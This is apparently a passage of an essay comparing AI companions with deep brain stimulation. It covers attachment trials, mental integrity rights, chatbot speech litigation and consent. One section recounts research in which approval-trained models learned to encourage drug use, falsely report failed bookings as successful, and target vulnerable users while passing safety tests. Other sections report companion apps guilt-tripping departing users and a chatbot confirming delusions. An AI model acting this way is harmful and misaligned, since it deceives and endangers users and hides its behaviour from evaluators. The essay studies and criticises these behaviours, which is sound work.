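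After a month, the warm versions had neither improved nor harmed people's emotional and social health compared with the cold ones. Participants felt slightly better straight after a chat, but this effect faded over the weeks. Letting the model use earlier conversations also made little difference to most outcomes, which is unexpected given how much companies advertise memory. The researchers used Llama-3.1-70B, a far smaller model than the leading systems, so a modern companion may have stronger effects.

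An earlier trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. It randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to different kinds of conversation. The people who used it longest each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialised less. This is the trial's most alarming result but also its least certain, because participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may talk for longer. Loneliness fell slightly overall, but the trial had no comparison group that used no chatbot, so the fall could just as well be due to the time of year.

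AI companions are not always habit-forming. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting with an AI companion or playing word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. Much may depend on how a company designs its product. The paper also describes an audit of six companion apps, five of which responded to users' goodbyes with emotional pressure, such as appeals to guilt, which kept people in the conversation longer.

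### How training on approval can produce manipulation

Someone presumably knew about those goodbye messages, but manipulation can also develop without anyone asking for it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a small model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all tests. A second model played the users and rated each reply thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training then made replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the rejected ones less likely, and the process repeated with the updated model.

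Suppose a user says that he is tempted to go back to drugs and would like some encouragement. A model's replies vary a little at random, so most of them discourage him but one is slightly more indulgent, and he approves of that one. After the next round of training, the typical reply is a bit more indulgent, and some replies go further still. In the experiments, the model started encouraging drug use, theft and violence after only a few rounds. Training rewards approval in the same way whether a reply deserved it or got it by pleasing or deceiving the user, so the model can learn to manipulate users without being instructed to.

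Deception developed in the same way. In one set-up, the model tried to book a trip and the booking system returned an error that the user could not see. Users disliked hearing about failed bookings, so training favoured replies that falsely said the trip was booked.

This happened even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded bad replies. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and everyone else sensible advice. It could tell them apart from hints in the conversations about what each user was like, and treating the two groups differently earned the most approval overall. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which average over many conversations, showed no change.

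The obvious remedies worked badly. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's test scores, which made it look safer than it was. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data was more effective, and it stopped the false confirmations in the booking example. But the trained model then began to talk users out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

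Williams and colleagues didn't test this on real users, which would have been expensive and ethically doubtful, and they designed the situations so that bad replies could win approval. Newer work with real people supports parts of the mechanism. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people gave higher ratings to the model that made them less willing to mend a quarrel. Kirk and colleagues found that first impressions, which are what companies typically collect, overstate how much people will like a warm model after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) deliberately made a small chatbot more persuasive. They trained a model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most and had the chatbot send that reply each time, which raised its effect on opinion from about six points to nine.

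*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic. They looked for potentially harmful conversations, meaning those that might leave users with false beliefs or in which users handed over moral judgments and personal decisions to Claude. These got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. The researchers then tested one of the models that predict user ratings, which companies use in training. Selecting the replies it scored highest made such behaviour neither much more nor much less common.

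### Delusions

In the most serious reports, people became convinced over long conversations with a chatbot that they were under surveillance or had a divine mission. Sharma and colleagues searched for such cases in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, using another Claude model to classify them. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) carried a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, for instance because Claude had confirmed a delusion. Some replies treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof of a conspiracy. In 0.048% of conversations, the user showed signs of having adopted a false belief. Some of these users ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators, and most showed no regret.

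These figures can't establish that Claude caused the delusions. The researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't know what the person had believed before it. Published case reports have a similar problem. Early psychosis may lead someone to sleep badly, distrust their friends and spend the night talking to a chatbot. The illness would then explain both the long conversations and the delusion. A decisive experiment would require affirming vulnerable people's delusions, which would be unethical.

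There is better reason to think that chatbots can make an existing delusion worse. In most conversations where the risk was moderate or severe, it grew as they went on. The user typically asked for confirmation, got it and built on it, while Claude seldom invented the false idea. A friend who agreed with every suspicion would be a bad influence on someone with paranoia, and a chatbot that did the same probably would be too.

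### How the effects compare with those of stimulation

Brain stimulation can take effect within seconds or minutes, and a nine-minute conversation with an AI can shift a political opinion. Attachment takes longer to develop. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, sadness at the end of conversations rose mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access to the model.

Making a chatbot less warm might not reduce users' attachment to it, whereas turning down a brain stimulator's amplitude is a reasonable response to unwanted effects. Attachment peaked at a warmth setting of about +0.5 and was lower at +1, where people seem to have found the model's behaviour off-putting. The typical model released in 2025 was at about +0.3, so making it warmer would probably increase attachment, but toning down an excessively warm companion might also increase it. The length of exposure matters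 too. A single conversation with a warm model had no effect on people's interest in AI companionship a month later, but four weeks of conversations did. Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI reduced loneliness most among people who had had their accounts longest, while daily minutes of use made no difference.

Neither patients with brain implants nor chatbot users reliably notice how the technology is affecting them. Relatives of Parkinson's patients have noticed impulsiveness that the patients missed. Chatbot users know that they are talking to a machine, yet they are bad at judging what it tells them. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants' sense that their conversation partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false. Patients usually know when a clinician has changed their implant's settings, whereas a company can alter a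 chatbot without telling anyone.

Some effects of brain stimulation stop when the current is turned off, though changes that build up over months may last. A chatbot's effect on beliefs can also outlast the conversations that caused it. About a seventh of the effect on political opinions remained after five to ten months with no further conversations. Much less is known about how attachment fades after a long relationship with an AI companion. In *Living with AI Companions*, 108 of the 439 people who answered the second survey had stopped using chatbots, but they had chosen to stop, so their answers can't show what happens to people who lose a companion they still want.

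## Whether changing a mind through the brain differs from changing it through words

A company needs a regulator's approval to sell an electrode that improves mood, but nobody needs approval to cheer up a friend. If this difference is justified because the electrode acts physically on the brain, most implant rules have little to do with chatbots. But it may be justified by something that usually accompanies physical intervention, such as the patient's inability to resist the effect. In that case, the rules could apply to any chatbot with the same feature.

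Most of this debate uses a distinction drawn by the legal scholars Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel, whose definition Ligthart (2025) quotes in *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology*. An indirect intervention reaches a person through the senses and then passes through her psychology, even if she never consciously notices it. A direct intervention reaches the brain by another route, as a drug or an electric current does. By this definition, all conversation is indirect, including everything a chatbot writes. The definition doesn't require a mind separate from the brain. Focquaert and Schermer (2015), replying to Bublitz in *Moral Enhancement*, agree with him that every intervention, including talk therapy, begins as a physical process in the brain.

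### The case for stricter control of direct interventions

The argument for treating direct interventions more strictly has five steps:

1. People have a strong claim to control their own minds.
2. Someone who hears or reads something can question it and reject it before it changes her. A current or a drug gives her no such chance, so it bypasses her reasons.
3. She may not notice a direct intervention while it is working, and she can't resist it by thinking harder.
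4. Direct interventions usually breach the body too, and people have a separate right to keep others out of their bodies.
5. The law should therefore forbid direct interventions without consent, and should leave indirect ones alone unless there is a special reason to restrict them.

In *Why Means Matter*, Bublitz argues, mainly on grounds of control, that direct interventions in the brain should be treated differently from indirect ones such as words. He would ban direct interventions with few exceptions and presume that indirect ones are permissible, especially when they are exercises of free speech.

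The argument concerns interventions without consent, whereas DBS patients agree to surgery and chatbot users choose to open an app. But Ligthart notes that people can consent, even implicitly, only to influences they are aware of. Someone who opens a companion app has agreed to a conversation, but it is much less clear that she has agreed to the effects that the company's training has made likely.

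### Levy's parity principle

The philosopher Neil Levy argues that the morality of changing someone's mind depends on how the change affects that person, and that the means are irrelevant. He calls this the parity principle.

Heinrichs (2017), in *Against Strong Ethical Parity*, quotes two versions of the ethical parity principle, which compares altering the brain with altering the external things people think with, such as notes and devices. In the weak version, the two are equally serious to the exact extent that the reasons for objecting to brain alterations also apply to external ones. The strong version relies on the extended mind thesis, the claim that a mind can include objects outside the head. In the standard example, Otto, who has dementia, looks up a museum's address in his notebook, while Inga recalls it. Defenders of the thesis count the notebook as part of Otto's mind because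 it does for him what memory does for Inga. Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* that, on this view, tearing out the page could violate Otto's mental integrity just as tampering with Inga's brain would violate hers.

Heinrichs objects that the strong version relies on a hidden premise that everything contributing to a mind deserves equal protection. That premise is doubtful. It is rude to cover the paper someone is using to do sums, but it is surely worse to use magnetic stimulation to disable the part of her brain that does them. In *Neuroethics and the Ethical Parity Principle* (2014), DeMarco and Ford also reject the strong version and substantially modify the weak one.

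The extended mind thesis is disputed, which is a reason for caution about its odd implications for AI companions. Tesink and colleagues, who explore the thesis without endorsing it, think the devices most likely to count as part of a person's mind are those in continuous two-way interaction with that person. A companion with months of stored memories might qualify. If so, a company that quietly rewrote those memories would be altering the user's mind as directly as a clinician who changes a stimulator's settings. The thesis would also give the user a claim to keep the companion, even if it had been bad for her.

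The weak version doesn't depend on that theory and is more useful here. It requires checking whether each reason for worrying about an electrode also applies to a chatbot.

Levy adds that, now and for the foreseeable future, indirect influences threaten people's autonomy far more often and more deeply than direct ones, so the distinction isn't even a good rule of thumb. Levy is probably right about frequency, but indirect threats are more common partly because everyone encounters advertising and propaganda, while few people have electrodes in their brains, and clinicians look after those who do. It doesn't follow that an average conversation deserves as much scrutiny as an average implant.

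### What a right to mental integrity would cover

Bublitz and Merkel find it strange that cutting someone's hair without permission can be a crime when deliberately causing mental suffering often isn't. In 2014 they proposed a right to mental self-determination, which would forbid severe interference that undermines people's control over their minds or exploits their existing mental weaknesses. *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity* (Douglas and Forsberg, 2021) lists their examples, which include an appetite stimulant in a restaurant's drinks, an implanted electrode that someone operates covertly, and subliminal images in an online shop. The images are an indirect intervention because they reach the customer through her eyes. Bublitz and Merkel drew the distinction between direct and indirect interventions, but they don't use it as the boundary of the right.

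Douglas and Forsberg give three reasons for recognising such a right, though they leave open whether these are strong enough. One appeals to intuition. A barista thinks a regular customer looks a little down and secretly puts a mild antidepressant in his coffee, which cheers him up for a few hours. Another thinks a customer looks wheezy and secretly adds an asthma drug. The bodily interference is about the same, but the antidepressant seems a more serious wrong, or at least a different kind. A duty not to interfere with other people's minds would explain why.

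Another reason is consistency. People usually defend rights over the body by saying that we own ourselves, or that we need such rights to run our own lives. Both arguments apply at least as well to the mind.

The remaining reason is that new technology weakens the objection that rights over the body already protect the mind enough. If your housemate came into your room at night and held a magnet above your scalp to dull the pain in your sore leg, a right against bodily interference might not cover what she did, because she never touched you.

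Douglas and Forsberg doubt that giving someone a persuasive argument would infringe the right, however much it changed her mind. They are less sure about techniques that keep people playing a game or scrolling. Douglas draws a clearer boundary in the book *Protecting Minds* (2026), where the right covers some changes to mental states caused by processes that are insensitive to the reasons for or against the change. It covers brain stimulation without consent, but also some psychological techniques, such as loot boxes (randomised rewards in computer games). *The Right to Mental Autonomy* sets a similar boundary by defining the right as one to form attitudes in light of reasons.

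Critics think a right like this would add nothing, because more familiar rights already cover the serious cases, or would forbid too much, because people influence each other's minds all the time without doing wrong. Aas, who defends the idea, attributes both objections to Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby and Peter Ubel. Ligthart discusses the example of someone you love sincerely telling you that you are a disappointment. This may be devastating, but nobody has a right not to hear it.

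Ligthart would have the right cover only significant interference without consent, and would let governments justify some of it. He would not restrict it to direct interventions, because that would give people less protection than they have now. The European Court of Human Rights already treats some threats and defamatory publications as attacks on psychological integrity. He would have courts consider directness later, when they decide whether an interference was justified. These rights mainly restrain governments, so they would not automatically bind a chatbot company.

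### Five ways to make someone feel better

Suppose a woman is miserable because she thinks her first novel is worthless. A brain stimulator or a prescribed drug could lift her mood. A friend could encourage her to keep writing. A chatbot could truthfully explain that one rejection is weak evidence of a book's quality. Or an AI companion could tell her every day for six months that she is brilliant, choosing its praise to suit the insecurities she has confided to it. Assume she ends up equally cheerful in each case.

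| What lifts her mood | Does it respond to reasons? | What can she see? | How can she stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulator | No | That she has it, and usually when the settings change | Turn it off, though removal needs surgery |
| Prescribed drug | No | What she is taking and why | Stop taking it, perhaps gradually |
| Friend's encouragement | Partly | Most of it, though friends have motives too | See less of the friend |
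| Truthful argument from a chatbot | Yes | The argument, which she can check | Close the app |
| Six months of personalised flattery | Hardly | The words, but not why the system chose them | Delete the app and lose the companion |

Changing someone's mind without giving her reasons can't be wrong in itself. A brain stimulator or an antidepressant would lift a novelist's mood whether her novel was good or terrible, and a friend's company may do the same. Few people object to any of these if she wants them. A chatbot that flatters her would also praise the novel whatever its quality, which makes the flattery more like the drug than like a truthful argument from another chatbot, although both chatbots use words. The flattery is worse than the drug in one respect. An antidepressant leaves her to judge the book for herself, whereas the flattery looks like evidence about the book, and she might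 give up her job because of it.

A defender of the direct–indirect distinction would reply that the person being praised can still doubt the praise. She can't doubt an electrical current in the same way, which is a good reason to regulate conversation more lightly. But people who can question a claim may still do it poorly, and participants in the political persuasion experiments were poor at spotting false claims. The philosopher Jesper Ryberg, whom Ligthart quotes, says that indirect influences are sometimes controllable but "quite often" are not.

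Concealment matters more than the route to the brain. A doctor and a barista could give someone the same antidepressant at the same dose, and it would reach the brain the same way. The barista does wrong because the customer doesn't know about the drug and hasn't agreed to it. The woman with the novel can read every word her companion writes, but she can't see which of her confidences the system has stored or what kind of reply its training rewarded. Elisabeth Shaw, in an exchange with Schermer and Focquaert (2015), considers sudden effects as one possible reason to treat passive interventions as more problematic. By that measure the companion looks better than a stimulator, but its effects are so gradual that the woman may not notice the change in herself.

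A gap in knowledge is not enough to make an influence wrong either. A neurologist knows far more about a stimulator than the patient does, but is supposed to use that knowledge for the patient's benefit. A company that sells AI companions may have other aims. *Ask ChatGPT* (2025) describes sycophancy as a tactic for keeping users engaged, though training on user ratings can also produce it unintentionally. Megan Garcia (2025), whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after months of talking to a companion, told a US Senate committee that chatbot memory "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". The persuasion experiments suggest that such knowledge adds little persuasive power, so for now the conflict of interest is the stronger reason for concern. However, none of those experiments lasted six months or used someone's confidences against them.

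The longer an effect lasts, the more is at stake, but its duration doesn't determine whether anyone did wrong. The truthful argument might change the woman's outlook for life, and that would be a success. Lasting effects become a problem when the influence was deceptive, because deleting the app won't undo them.

Friendships and marriages are hard to leave, and people value them partly for that reason. It is different when a company benefits from the difficulty and adds to it, as with companion apps that respond to goodbyes with appeals to guilt. An implant is physically much harder to stop using than an app, but its maker doesn't usually design it to make the patient feel guilty about turning it off.

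The housemate with the magnet shows that an intervention can be wrong without breaching the body. Surgery still needs its own rules because it can cause infections and bleeding. Apart from those risks, the physical route is better seen as a warning sign, because people usually can't assess what an electric current is doing to them and it makes sense to have someone else check. The same reasoning applies to an AI companion whose influence doesn't depend on whether what it says is true, whose workings the user can't see, and whose maker gains from her attachment. It doesn't apply to a chatbot that gives her a sound argument, even if the argument changes her life.

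### Whether chatbot output is protected speech

In the United States, the Constitution's First Amendment is also an obstacle to rules for chatbots. It prevents the government from restricting most speech, including false, hurtful or manipulative speech. The American Enterprise Institute's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* argues that if the amendment protects chatbot output, most claims for compensation, including negligence claims, would probably fail. Plaintiffs would then have to meet the Supreme Court's demanding test for incitement to violence.

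Garcia's lawsuit over her son's death, against the company behind the companion app Character.AI, was an early test. The company, Character Technologies, asked the court to dismiss the case, partly on free speech grounds. It compared its AI characters to the non-player characters in video games, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of a federal district court in Florida allowed most of the lawsuit to go ahead. Legal Newsline quotes her as saying she was "not prepared to hold that Character.AI's output is speech", because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech.

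According to *The Listener's First Amendment*, Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' First Amendment rights, and left open whether the output was speech. Her ruling was therefore narrower than some headlines suggested when they reported that chatbots have no free speech protection. She let claims about defective design and failure to warn proceed, and dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

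The free speech group FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls the judge's analysis cursory and notes that the First Amendment has blocked similar claims against other media for decades. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that AI output is speech rather than conduct, and that the alternative, letting the government decide what an AI may tell people, would be clearly worse. This argument is most persuasive when applied to users, because someone who asks a chatbot about abortion or a war has an interest in getting an answer that no official has edited, even if no human chose the words.

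Later decisions have not settled the matter. In July 2026 a court refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's lawsuit against Google over false statements by its AI, as Claims Journal reported in *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). But defamation has long been an exception to free speech protection, so the decision reveals little about how courts would treat flattery or emotional pressure. In August a federal court in San Jose refused requests from several large technology companies in a case that depended partly on how they recommend content. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which is hostile to the ruling, says the court held that a company's decision to block speech is protected but its decision to recommend speech isn't. If other courts agree, plaintiffs could compare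 an AI companion's choice of reply to a recommendation, although a companion writes its own material and a news feed mostly sorts other people's.

More rulings are likely. A widow is suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged role in a mass shooting at Florida State University, and she argues that the First Amendment does not protect the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate lawsuits against OpenAI that eight state attorneys general announced on 14 October 2026. Florida had already sued, and Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects its lawsuit to guide other plaintiffs and lawmakers whether or not the state wins.

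### Regulating the product without judging opinions

Conway's order suggests a way around part of the problem. Libertarian Guide's *AI, Free Speech, and Duty* quotes her as treating the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included failing to confirm users' ages and giving them too little control over indecent content. A court can decide whether an app should check ages without judging what its characters say.

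Lawmakers could make the same distinction. A law that stopped chatbots from advising users to leave their husbands would regulate content and would be very hard to defend in an American court. A design rule could require a companion chatbot to end the conversation when the user says goodbye. A testing rule could require the company to compare users of different versions to find out whether one made them more dependent, regardless of what they talked about. A disclosure rule could require the company to tell users when it had changed the model or the persona. All three rules have counterparts in implant regulation, and none requires an official to approve an opinion.

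The distinction isn't always clear. A company could argue that choosing a warm persona is an editorial decision, like a magazine's choice of tone. American courts also sometimes treat compulsory disclosures as restrictions on speech. A ban on guilt-tripping users who want to leave would have to refer to what the chatbot says, so a rule requiring the chatbot to end the conversation is legally safer.

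Flattery is the hardest case because it consists entirely of words. A regulator could still test for it without deciding which praise is deserved, by giving a chatbot the same business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a competitor's, and checking whether the assessment changes. A chatbot that praised everything would pass this test, so the regulator would also need to plant an obvious error in the plan and check whether the chatbot mentions it.

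## Consent when the product changes the person who consents

A user may know that her AI companion flatters her and still want it to. Adults agree to many things that will change them, from antidepressants to military service, and a regulator would need a good reason to overrule them. Medicine also gives consent great weight, and drilling into a patient's skull without it is usually assault. But consent works best when the patient wants roughly the same things after the operation as before it. Deep brain stimulation can change what a patient wants, and the experiments with chatbots suggest that an AI companion can also change what a user wants.

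### What makes consent valid

A signature is only evidence of consent. *Informed Consent Decision-Making in Deep Brain Stimulation* (Mandarelli, Moretti and colleagues, 2018) states that consent is valid only if doctors disclose accurate and complete information, the patient has the mental capacity to decide, and the decision is voluntary. Research participants must also understand that they can withdraw.

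Before DBS, doctors have to explain the surgery and anaesthesia, the risks and benefits, the alternatives and the likely results. The details depend on the disease and the part of the brain being stimulated. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* cites an estimate that 4% of patients who receive stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus develop hypomania, a milder form of mania with raised mood, extra energy and less need for sleep. Doctors should instead tell a patient with tremor that stimulation of the thalamus can lose its effect over time, with reported rates as high as 70%.

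Capacity consists of four abilities. The patient must be able to understand the facts and retain them. She must also appreciate that they apply to her. Someone who can recite the risk of mania but is certain it only happens to other people lacks this ability. She must be able to reason about her options, such as by comparing daily life after surgery with daily life on medication. Finally, she must be able to express a choice. *Ethical considerations in rapid and novel treatments in psychiatry* adds that this choice should be relatively stable unless new information gives her a reason to change it.

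Requiring a patient's choice to be stable is awkward when the treatment changes what she wants. A patient who consents to brain stimulation while it is on and refuses it while it is off doesn't have a stable choice, even if she reasons well both times.

### How clinics and trials obtain consent

Illness can weaken any of these abilities. According to figures cited by Mandarelli and colleagues, almost a quarter of people with Parkinson's disease have mild cognitive impairment at diagnosis, and about 90% have a major neurocognitive disorder, such as dementia, by the end stage. Depression can make patients too pessimistic about surgery. But a diagnosis alone doesn't show whether someone can consent, because incapacity is linked more to specific symptoms, such as mania and psychosis, than to particular diseases. One pilot trial enrolled six people with Parkinson's dementia whom the researchers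 considered capable of consenting.

Clinicians can test capacity with structured interviews. The best-supported are the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tools, which have one version for treatment and another for research. There is little evidence about how well DBS patients do on these tests. Mandarelli and colleagues found no studies that specifically assessed the decision-making capacity of DBS patients with dystonia, essential tremor or Tourette syndrome.

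Some places also require approval from an outside body. *Nothing to Lose, Absolutely Everything to Gain* describes people in Victoria, Australia, who needed permission from a mental health tribunal to have DBS for depression. Three tribunal members met the candidate, the clinical team and, if needed, a support person, and assessed whether the procedure was suitable and whether the candidate could consent. Most candidates found the hearing stressful and burdensome. The requirement may also stigmatise mental illness, since cognitive impairment is common in Parkinson's too.

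People who have tried every other treatment may hope for too much. Some trial participants also mistake research for ordinary care and assume that the study is designed to benefit them. Researchers call this the therapeutic misconception, and it can persist even when the consent form is accurate. Families can also influence the decision. In *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, a Dutch paper on the ethics of deep brain stimulation in psychiatry, Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) warn researchers to make sure that a participant's motivation is her own and doesn't come from pressure by a partner or carer.

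Consent to implant surgery doesn't cover everything that follows. A patient on tablets can stop taking them, and a patient in psychotherapy can ignore the therapist's advice, but a patient with deep brain stimulation (DBS) largely depends on a doctor to change the settings. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert conclude that the doctor must check at each stage that the patient has understood and agrees with the adjustments. A chatbot user can ignore the chatbot's advice too, but if the company changes the model, she can't adjust it herself.

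Relatives can help patients notice changes, as the studies of impulsiveness after surgery suggest. For the master's thesis *Staying "True to You" with Deep Brain Stimulation*, Hurley (2024) designed an exercise in which the patient and a caregiver each describe the patient's personality and identity before the operation. If the caregiver later thinks the patient has changed, they can refer back to these descriptions. The patient still makes the decisions about further treatment, but can take the caregiver's view into account.

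*Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, a Nautilus extract from a book by the science writer Lone Frank, retells a 1986 case that gives one reason to limit patients' control over their own stimulation. A woman with chronic pain had an electrode in her thalamus and a device that let her stimulate herself and adjust the current. She found the sensation erotic and spent whole days pressing the button, often at nearly full power. Over two years she neglected her hygiene, lost interest in her husband and children, and developed an open sore on the finger she used. Her family eventually urged her to get help.

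### When the device adjusts itself

A patient with a traditional stimulator can in principle agree to every change of settings, because a person makes each one. A closed-loop stimulator changes its output by itself, perhaps many times a day. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, discusses an implant for epilepsy that would treat a predicted seizure without asking the patient first. The patient may not have time to answer, so they have to consent in advance to a way of making decisions: which signals the device responds to, how strongly it may respond and when a person can overrule it.

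This is reasonable for seizures, which hardly anyone wants. Mood is more difficult. Richter discusses Cora, an invented patient whose implant detects signs of depression and stimulates her brain to relieve them. When Cora goes to a funeral, her sadness is appropriate, but the implant measures nerve activity and has no information about where she is. She might feel oddly cheerful at the graveside and not know why. In interviews that Hurley cites, more than half of the researchers working on such devices raised concerns about patients' autonomy and control over their stimulation.

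The implant could ask Cora before each adjustment, but Richter thinks this would be impractical several times a day. Asking would also make her responsible for understanding how the implant works in every situation. An off switch is simpler, and Richter considers it essential that patients can disengage from the device at any time. But the switch helps only patients who notice that something is wrong, and patients are most likely to miss gradual changes.

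The same difficulty is more extreme with AI companions. A user could not consent separately to the influence of each reply, and asking her to would ruin the conversation. She can only consent to a process that will adapt to her in ways neither she nor the company can list beforehand.

### Manic or bedridden

The hardest published case is that of a 62-year-old Dutchman with advanced Parkinson's disease. In *Manipulation of mental competence*, Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues (2004) report that he entered hospital with mania caused by his brain stimulator, three years after it was implanted. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas about himself and had run up serious debts. A mood stabiliser didn't help. Adjusting the stimulator restored his normal mood, insight and judgment, but his Parkinson's symptoms then became so severe that he couldn't leave his bed.

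The doctors found no setting between the two states. He could live in a nursing home with the stimulation off, clear-minded but hardly able to move, or on a psychiatric ward with it on, manic but able to move fairly well and manage everyday activities. After a long ethical discussion, the doctors put the choice to him with the stimulation off, because they considered him competent to decide in that condition. He chose stimulation and, in line with his wishes, was legally committed to a long-stay ward of the regional psychiatric hospital.

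Philosophers disagree about this case. Richter quotes Walter Glannon, who finds it paradoxical that the patient used his autonomy to agree to a treatment that would take it away. Felicitas Kraemer suggests that the patient may have cared more about authenticity than autonomy, and perhaps felt like himself only when stimulated. Richter objects that this is speculation, since there is no testimony from the patient about it and he may simply have hated being unable to move.

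The doctors' procedure was sensible. They asked him when he could reason, and he had already lived in both conditions, so he was better informed than almost anyone who signs a consent form before surgery. Being bedridden must have affected his answer, but it was one of the two conditions he was choosing between, so he had good reason to take it into account. The committal also gave him some protection from his own decisions once he could no longer judge his own interests, which the right to choose alone would not have done.

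His choice also didn't have to be final, because doctors could turn the stimulation down after some months and ask him again. A chatbot's effect on a user's thinking can't be turned down this way, so the user can never judge the change without being influenced by it.

### A request to be a little happier

A German patient wanted more stimulation for a less desperate reason. According to Nautilus, the 33-year-old man had obsessive-compulsive disorder and severe anxiety, and electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain's reward system, had relieved his symptoms fairly well. He came to a hospital in Tübingen because the battery needed replacing. The neurologist Matthis Synofzik, who described the case with two colleagues in 2012, then tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to rate his wellbeing, anxiety and inner tension from 1 to 10.

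At 1 volt the patient rated his happiness at about 2 and his anxiety at 8. At 2 volts the ratings were 3 and 6. At 4 volts his happiness reached 10, his anxiety disappeared and he smiled broadly, comparing the feeling to being high on drugs. At 5 volts he called it "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose to 7. The two men settled on 3 volts, where both his happiness and anxiety were roughly normal.

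Before going home the next day, the patient asked for a higher setting. He said he felt fine but wanted to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused and explained that permanent elation might be unhealthy, because people need room for their moods to rise and fall with events. The patient accepted this and agreed to return for check-ups. He stopped coming after a short time, and nobody knows what became of him.

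He wasn't manic when he asked, so Synofzik couldn't dismiss the request as a symptom. Synofzik and his colleagues argued that doctors have no duty to exceed established therapeutic levels because a patient wants them to, just as heart patients don't calibrate their own pacemakers. Nautilus replies that few people know how to regulate a heartbeat, while everyone is an expert on their own mood. This is a fair point, but the patient had felt 4 volts for only a few minutes, and neither he nor Synofzik knew what it would do to him over a year. The three doctors objected that nobody had shown that raising someone's happiness with electrodes benefits people, and that it cost a great deal, but they did not think it was necessarily unethical.

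Consent gives a patient the right to refuse treatment but not the right to receive any treatment he asks for, so a doctor can say no. Someone who asks for a more affectionate AI companion usually faces no such obstacle. She can change the persona's instructions or move to another app, and the company has a commercial reason to give her what she wants.

### Whose judgment should count

One answer is to rely on the patient's judgment before surgery, when the implant has not yet influenced him, since he is the one who takes the risk. But he can only guess what life with the implant will be like, and his illness may have shaped his values. Adrian, the man with obsessive-compulsive disorder whom de Haan and colleagues interviewed, had been ill since he was 13, so he was not a neutral judge of recovery before surgery.

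The difficulty is clearer in anorexia. *The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa* (Maslen, Pugh and Savulescu, 2015) considers stimulation that would make food more appealing. Some patients in early recovery have decided that survival matters more than thinness but still can't bring themselves to eat. A stronger appetite would help them do what they already think is right. Other patients still value extreme thinness for its own sake. The same change could set their appetite against their values and leave them in what the paper, quoting researchers in the field, calls a "psychological hell". Yet respecting these patients' earlier judgment would also mean respecting values that are part of their illness.

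After stimulation changes a patient, she knows what her new life is like. Most participants in de Haan and colleagues' interviews approved of how they had changed, and their approval surely counts for something, but it counts for less if the stimulation produced it. Severe apathy, a side effect discussed in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, may change what a patient values. Someone who no longer cares about her old friends is unlikely to report losing them as a side effect.

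Requiring both the earlier and the later self to approve would not always prevent harm, because both can agree on something harmful. The rule would catch the case of the apathetic patient if she had said beforehand that her friends mattered to her. But the German patient wanted more current at 3 volts, and at 4 volts he was delighted with it. The woman with the pain electrode presumably wanted the button before she became absorbed in it and certainly wanted it afterwards. When each small step makes the next one attractive, the person may never disagree with her earlier self.

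Requiring a patient's agreement both before and after the change can be too strict. A depressed patient might refuse a good change because she expects nothing to help, but may endorse it afterward.

Advance instructions let a patient decide, while he is still competent, how others should treat him later. A Ulysses contract is a strong version, in which someone asks others to ignore what he says later, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. Some critics worry that such contracts fail if the signer has turned into a different person. Pugh accepts that if the signer really had ceased to exist, his instructions could do him no good and might harm the person who replaced him. But deep brain stimulation (DBS) almost never changes a patient that much, so the worry rarely applies to it.

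Richter thinks advance instructions could help when a patient falls into an untreatable manic state and can't decide for himself. But if the implant has changed only his personality, Richter argues, removing it against his will would be far too intrusive, even if he had asked for that beforehand. Someone who becomes rude and likes the change is still competent. This distinction seems right, because a person's earlier wishes should have much less authority when he can decide for himself than when he can't.

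### Ten evenings with friends or a companion

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically. Engineers usually train an AI system to maximize its total score on a fixed measure of what people want, called a reward function. In the paper's model, the reward function depends on the person's state of mind, which the AI's actions can change.

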